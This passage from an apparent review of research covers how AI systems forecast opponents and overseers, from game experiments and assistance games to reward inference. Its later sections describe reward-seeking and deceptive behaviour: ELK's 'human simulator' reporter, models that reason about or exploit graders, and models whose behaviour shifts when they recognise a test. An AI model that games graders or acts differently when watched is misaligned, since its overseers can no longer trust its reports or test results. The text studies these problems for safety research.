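GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly didn't favour particular letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included its beliefs about the opponent in its reasoning, so it made a forecast before choosing without being asked. This may be why asking for a forecast, which helped GPT-4 so much, is less necessary for reasoning models.

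The results from *GENSTRAT* support the same conclusion, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly once they knew their opponent's program. So the strongest models may now be limited more by how well they forecast an opponent's move than by how well they respond to it, at least in short games with clear payoffs.

Small models still show a wide gap between their stated beliefs and their moves. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and two kinds of poker. The researchers checked how often each model's move was a best response to its stated belief, leaving out cases where the model ignored the state of the game. Compared with chance, the rate was 19 percentage points higher for the Qwen model, 17 points higher for the Mistral model and 4 points lower for the OLMo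 model. But the researchers told the models to assume an unexploitable opponent only when asking about beliefs, not when asking for moves, so some of the mismatch may come from the wording.

Long and complicated interactions are harder to score, because nobody knows the best response. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and predicted each other's next action every turn. The study places actions on a scale of escalation, on which a strategic nuclear threat counts as 850. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also exploited patterns it found in its opponents' behaviour, which suggests that its forecasts shaped its moves. But the averages understate how much the errors mattered, because the models' predictions were sometimes badly wrong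 at the most important moments.

### What a weak correlation can mean

Models' playing strength can be only weakly related to the accuracy of their forecasts simply because the models don't use those forecasts when choosing moves, so a weak relationship doesn't show that the two abilities are separate. The six Llama 2 models that Riemer and colleagues tested are an extreme example. Their accuracy and regret have a correlation of 0.95, so the better forecasters played worse. If each model had followed its own predictions, the most accurate forecaster would have played best and the least accurate worst. Six closely related models can't establish a general rule, but they show that the correlation can depend entirely on whether and how models use their forecasts to choose moves.

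The correlation between forecasts and moves can also be weak when players use their forecasts perfectly. Sobotka and colleagues found a correlation below 0.15 between the probability Llama gave to playing A and its belief that the opponent would play A. But the payoffs changed from game to game, so the same belief sometimes made A the better move and sometimes B. Over many games, even a perfect player's choices would show almost no correlation with its beliefs. A fair test has to compare each choice with the best response in that game.

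A model can even play best when its forecasts are least accurate. In another of their experiments, Llama had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. In the version where its beliefs about the type were least accurate, it chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

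Researchers can separate these explanations by also measuring what each model would earn if it followed its own forecast, and how well it plays when given a correct one. A model that does well on the first measure but badly on the second can predict the other players but can't turn a prediction into a good move. Its game results would then understate how well it predicts others.

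## AI systems that model their overseers

An AI system's overseers are the people who instruct, check, grade or correct it, and they are usually the people it most needs to predict. One reason is that instructions are incomplete. Someone who asks for a shorter report probably doesn't want the conclusion removed, and a system can work that out only from what it knows about people who make such requests. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that graders judge to be good, so a model that predicts those judgements well has an advantage. Accurate prediction can therefore help a system do what its overseers want, or merely get their approval.

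### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem of incomplete instructions as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, while the robot knows only how likely each possible one is. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*. The robot gains by learning what the human wants, but it doesn't come to want the same things for itself. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help them get coffee.

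In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a robot observes a person and infers the reward that would make their behaviour optimal. The method assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them can often do better by teaching it.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose the robot starts by thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the true value is 0.51. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, since those are worth slightly more. The robot concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 more paperclips, so the total value is 92 · 0.51 = 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead,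 the robot makes 50 of both, and the total is 1 + 50 = 51. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot does afterwards. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

This reasoning resembles the level-k model from behavioural game theory. The person at the lowest level ignores the robot. The robot best-responds to that person, and a person one level higher best-responds to that robot by teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) borrows this idea but stops the chain of best responses early so that a robot can compute its strategy as it works. The result is exact for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

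As in the beauty contest, a player can go wrong by misjudging the other player's level of reasoning. If someone turns a thermostat down to 14°C to teach the system that 22°C is too warm, a system that takes the setting literally will make the house too cold. A system that interprets the setting as a lesson will leave the house too warm if the person really wants 14°C.

The best pair of strategies in an assistance game also depends on the human and the robot being able to coordinate beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that real pairs can't count on this, so they may fail in the same way as self-play programs that have learned different conventions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how much prior agreement can help. It gives learning methods for both sides and measures how far their total reward over T rounds falls short of about 63% of the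 best possible total. This shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) without prior agreement, but roughly as √T if the two sides start with a shared code that links the human's actions to the assistant's strategies. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 100. However, the guarantee requires the human to follow one of the methods too, which real people won't do exactly.

Experiments with assistance games have also been small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier ones typically used simple grid worlds and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. An overseer's wishes about a legal contract or a large program are much harder to list.

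### Reading a noisy choice

People make mistakes, so a system that learns from their choices has to allow for error. The usual way is to assume that a person chooses action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)),

where R(a) is how much the person values the result and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*. The formula is the one that quantal response equilibrium uses for noisy players, with β in place of λ.

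Suppose a system is told that one of two options, A and B, is worth 1 more to the overseer than the other, but not which. It then observes the overseer choose A. The probability of that choice is e^β/(1 + e^β) if A is better and 1/(1 + e^β) if B is better, so observing it multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β.

| | If β is 5 | If β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the overseer picks the worse option | 0.7% | 38% |
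| Odds for A after one choice of A | 148 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 |
| Odds for A after six choices of A and four of B | about 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

If the true β is 0.5 and the system assumes 5, it will treat a mistaken choice as near-certain proof of what the overseer wants. This can change what the system does. Suppose asking the overseer which option they prefer would reduce the payoff by 0.1 and always produce the right answer. Acting on the single choice without asking loses 0.38 on average, so asking is better. But the system expects to lose only 0.007, so it acts without asking.

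GPT-4o expected people to be more rational than they are when it predicted their choices between gambles. A language model could make the same mistake when interpreting an overseer's instructions and corrections. If a system instead assumes the overseer is less rational than they are, by setting β too low, it will ask about things the overseer has already made clear.

### When the model of the person is wrong

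Getting β right isn't enough if people's errors follow a pattern. Suppose an overseer prefers B by 1, but the screen always lists A first, so they choose A 60% of the time. After 50 choices, a system will typically have seen 30 of A and 20 of B. Even with β at 0.5, it will put the odds that the overseer prefers A at 148 to 1. More data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer, because it can't represent a person who favours the top of a list.

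*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much people's irrationality and a wrong model of it each harm attempts to infer their rewards. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation, researchers inferred simulated people's rewards using either a correct model of each person's irrationality or a model that treated everyone as noisily rational with β = 10. The wrong model made the inferences much less accurate, an effect far larger than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't notice a larger one further away. A system that assumes they saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

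Some kinds of irrationality made a person's rewards easier to infer when the system had the right model of that irrationality. A perfectly rational person always chooses A over B, whether A is slightly better or much better. Someone who sometimes chooses wrongly does so less often when the difference is larger, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer A.

No model of people is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort conclusions about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

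The noisy-rational formula can illustrate both results. With β = 1, if someone chooses A over B with probability p, the difference in value between A and B is ln[p/(1 − p)]. This difference is 4.6 if p is 99% and 9.2 if p is 99.99%, so a change of less than one percentage point doubles the estimate. The estimate grows without limit as p approaches 100%. But if p stays between 10% and 90%, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by at most about 0.1. A system can therefore learn more safely from choices that people find fairly difficult than from ones they almost never get wrong.

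Predicting a person's every choice perfectly would still not be enough to work out what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Someone who chooses A 62% of the time may prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake, prefer B but tend to act against their own interests, or have no preference and choose A more often out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so more observation can't show which is right.

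Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of people's choices isn't enough to work out what they want, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. A system also needs assumptions about people, for example that they usually mean it when they call something a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and human writing is full of them, so a language model may well learn them. But accurate predictions of people's choices can't justify these assumptions, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show that a system had understood what its overseers want.

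### What the overseer believed

An overseer's feedback also depends on what they think the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, 2025) proposes that a system should model those beliefs when it interprets feedback on tasks so complex that evaluators misunderstand what it did.

Suppose a reviewer rates two programs, neither of which works. The reviewer is 90% sure that the first one works and rates it 9 out of 10, but is only 50% sure about the second and rates it 5. A system that links the ratings to what actually happened will learn that broken programs are worth 9 and 5. A system that knows the reviewer's beliefs can instead solve

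0.9w + 0.1b = 9 and 0.5w + 0.5b = 5,

where w is the value of a working program and b that of a broken one. The answer is w = 10 and b = 0, so the system learns from two mistaken ratings that broken programs are worthless.

This works only if the reviewer's beliefs vary enough from program to program. If the reviewer had been 90% sure about every program, the system would have one equation and two unknowns. Lang and Forré analyse when such ambiguity remains. They also show that a system doesn't always need an exact model of the beliefs, and suggest that the internal representations of large language models might provide a good enough one. That proposal is preliminary and depends on how accurately language models represent what reviewers think.

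When an AI system has several overseers, their feedback can also become strategic. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves people with different preferences and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person has a reason to exaggerate so that the robot favours them. In one version, people show their preferences by choosing among options that affect their own payoffs, so misleading the robot means accepting options they like less. The paper examines how far this discourages them from misleading it. The robot has to work out why a person would exaggerate and by how much, and skill at games might help it do so.

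### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

In assistance games, the robot is rewarded for what the human actually wants. In practice, developers usually have to train a system on what people judge to be good, and people can be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate a possible consequence with an AI system that runs a vault protecting a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Under some plans, the diamond would be gone but would still look safe on camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must account for this somewhere in its calculations.

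The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* states in human terms what the predictor has inferred. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

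If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get perfect scores, so the scores are no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better. For example, if they mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, the translator matches 980 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000. The two reporters give different answers in a case too complicated for people to follow, where the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

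Of the two reporters, the simulator forecasts human judgements more accurately. In this case, that accuracy makes the system less useful to its overseers, because they already know what they would conclude from the video.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible situation in which it goes wrong. They don't claim that training will usually produce a simulator. Several simple fixes fail this test. For example, developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers should vary with details that aren't visible on camera. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator could also do well under this rule by using the predictor's activity as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable.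 Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this randomized simulator is also simpler and faster than a translator.

A simulator does well in training only if it models people accurately. Otherwise, its answers will differ from the labels, and training will push the system towards something else. How likely this problem is therefore depends partly on how well AI systems can predict their overseers.

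### Models that reason about their graders

In training, a *grader* scores a model's answers. It can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 describe models that reason about graders nobody has mentioned to them.

At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of the reasoning model o3 from a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. Metagaming became more common during this stage, in tests of both alignment and ability. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. In everyday use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses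 they sampled.

The increase doesn't mean that the model understood its graders better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. In one test, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model about to enter alignment training that reasoned through several layers of what the designers would want it to think they wanted. This reasoning "permits nearly any interpretation". A model can reason further about its graders and predict them less accurately, like someone who reasons many steps deep in the beauty contest.

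Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's beliefs about what graders reward affect its behavior. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's texts said that graders reward one style of code while the model's developers prefer another, and the second copy's texts said the reverse. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the first style minus how often the second copy does. If they use it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the developers'.

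The gap grew across successive versions of o3 from its capabilities training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to exploit flaws in grading. The late version of o3 was also honest much more often after reading that graders reward honesty than after reading that they reward completing the task.

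Because the researchers planted the models' beliefs about graders, these results show how strongly the models respond to a forecast of the grader, not how accurate their own forecasts are. Language models often fail to act on their predictions about an opponent in a game, but these models acted on what they had read about graders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to testing accuracy. The company's researchers translated a related model's internal activity during coding tasks into text and checked the results with linear probes. They found that the model often internally represented a grader without mentioning one, and that this became more common as training went on, in the tasks where graders were easiest to exploit. Most of the time the model seemed only to expect a grade, but sometimes it seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader.

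When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model became less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The graders also gave it lower scores. This suggests that the model had learned something true about what these graders reward, although the suppression mainly affected style. The representations were less common when Anthropic staff used the model for real work.

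The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts only cases in which the model mentions a grader in its output. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned one in most of the longer coding tasks, even though their instructions didn't. The rate then stayed roughly level. In tasks related to alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases.

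Later models seem to act more often on their awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's figures, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of simulated test conversations for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test may still wrongly predict what the testers want to see.

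### Whether strategic skill is what matters

One position is that strategic skill won't by itself give an AI system an accurate model of its overseers. Self-play contains no information about people, and better reasoning can't make up for what a system doesn't know about a particular reviewer. Skill may even make its predictions worse if the system expects overseers to reason as well as it does. The models that considered more and more ideas about their graders fit this position, since they could reason well but had no reliable way to choose between the ideas.

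The opposing position is that AI systems get this model from elsewhere, whatever their skill at games. Human writing is full of instructions, complaints, reviews and corrections, and post-training adds a great deal of information about what graders like. The formula given earlier for post-training shows how much a model could learn from this. If α is the strength of the pull towards the base model (called β earlier), the formula can be rearranged to give the difference in reward between answers x and y:

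r(x) − r(y) = α{ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] − ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]}.

Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 20%, and the post-trained model gives them 40% and 5%. If training worked perfectly with α = 0.5, the first answer must have earned 0.5 · ln 8 ≈ 1.04 more reward than the second. Anyone with both models could then recover exactly how the graders compared the answers, even if the model had never played a game.

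This argument shows that the two models together contain the information, but it doesn't show that the post-trained model can use it to answer a question about what a reviewer will think. The information is also about the graders used in training, many of which are programs or other models, and the kinds of answers they scored. A model might predict those graders almost perfectly and still misjudge a hospital manager who asks it to reorganise a rota.

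Both positions can be right, but about different situations. Text and feedback may be enough for a model to predict an overseer who resembles the people and graders it learned from. When the overseer is unusual or the task is of a new kind, the model has to work out what the person knows and wants, and general reasoning ability may help. The disagreement is mostly about how often such cases arise and how much skill helps in them.

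If skill doesn't bring an accurate model of overseers, then high scores in games, mathematics or coding are weak evidence that an AI system will understand an instruction as its author meant it. A very capable system could misread its overseers with great confidence, so developers would have to test for this understanding separately, and test again after any training that improves performance.

If text and feedback give a system an accurate model of its overseers, evaluators should assume that even a system that plays games badly may be able to predict what they hope to see, much as Maia-2 contained more knowledge of chess than its weak play showed. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators would learn more by changing what a system believes about its graders and checking whether its behaviour changes, as Højmark and colleagues did.

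### Testing forecasts of reviewers' verdicts

Researchers could test these positions by asking models to forecast reviewers' verdicts on work that is new to both the models and their graders. They would need models whose playing strength is known, such as the twelve in the *GENSTRAT* tournament. Several people would review each piece of work and approve or reject it. Each model would then receive the work and a description of the reviewers, and estimate the probability of approval. Researchers could score the forecasts by the squared difference between each one and the share of reviewers who approved.

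The test has to distinguish the AI's knowledge of the reviewers from its knowledge of the work. Suppose the reviewers have given one verdict on each of 200 changes to computer programs, and the researchers have established which changes are correct.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 110 | 10 |
| Faulty changes | 30 | 50 |

A model that always judges correctly whether code works, but has no information about reviewers, could forecast approval for every correct change and rejection for every faulty one. Its forecasts would be right 160 times out of 200, or 80%, compared with 70% for forecasting approval every time. Stronger models are generally better at judging code, so their forecasts would be more accurate even if they modeled reviewers no better than weaker models do.

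Researchers should therefore also report results separately for the 40 changes that the reviewers judged wrongly, where the perfect judge of code gets every forecast wrong. These results show whether a model can predict what reviewers miss. They should be read alongside the results for the other 160 changes, because a model that always expected reviewers to be wrong would do well on the 40 but fail on the rest.

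A correlation between accuracy and playing strength can't distinguish the two positions on its own, because both allow the two to be unrelated. The forecasts therefore also need a standard of comparison. A second group of reviewers could judge the same work, which would show how well one group's verdicts predict another's. Even weak players should come close to that standard if text and feedback are enough, while strong and weak players alike could fall well short of it if they aren't. A clear rise in accuracy with playing strength, among models with similar training on feedback, would count against both positions in their simplest form.

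With only twelve models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even then it wouldn't establish a cause. Training copies of a single model would give better evidence. One copy could practise games for payoffs alone, while another learned from the reviewers' past verdicts for the same amount of training. Both copies and the original would then predict verdicts on new work, first by the same reviewers and then by reviewers from another field. If the copy that practised games improved, strategic skill would have helped it predict overseers. If only the copy that learned from verdicts improved, the results for reviewers from another field would show how far its knowledge applies beyond the reviewers it learned from.
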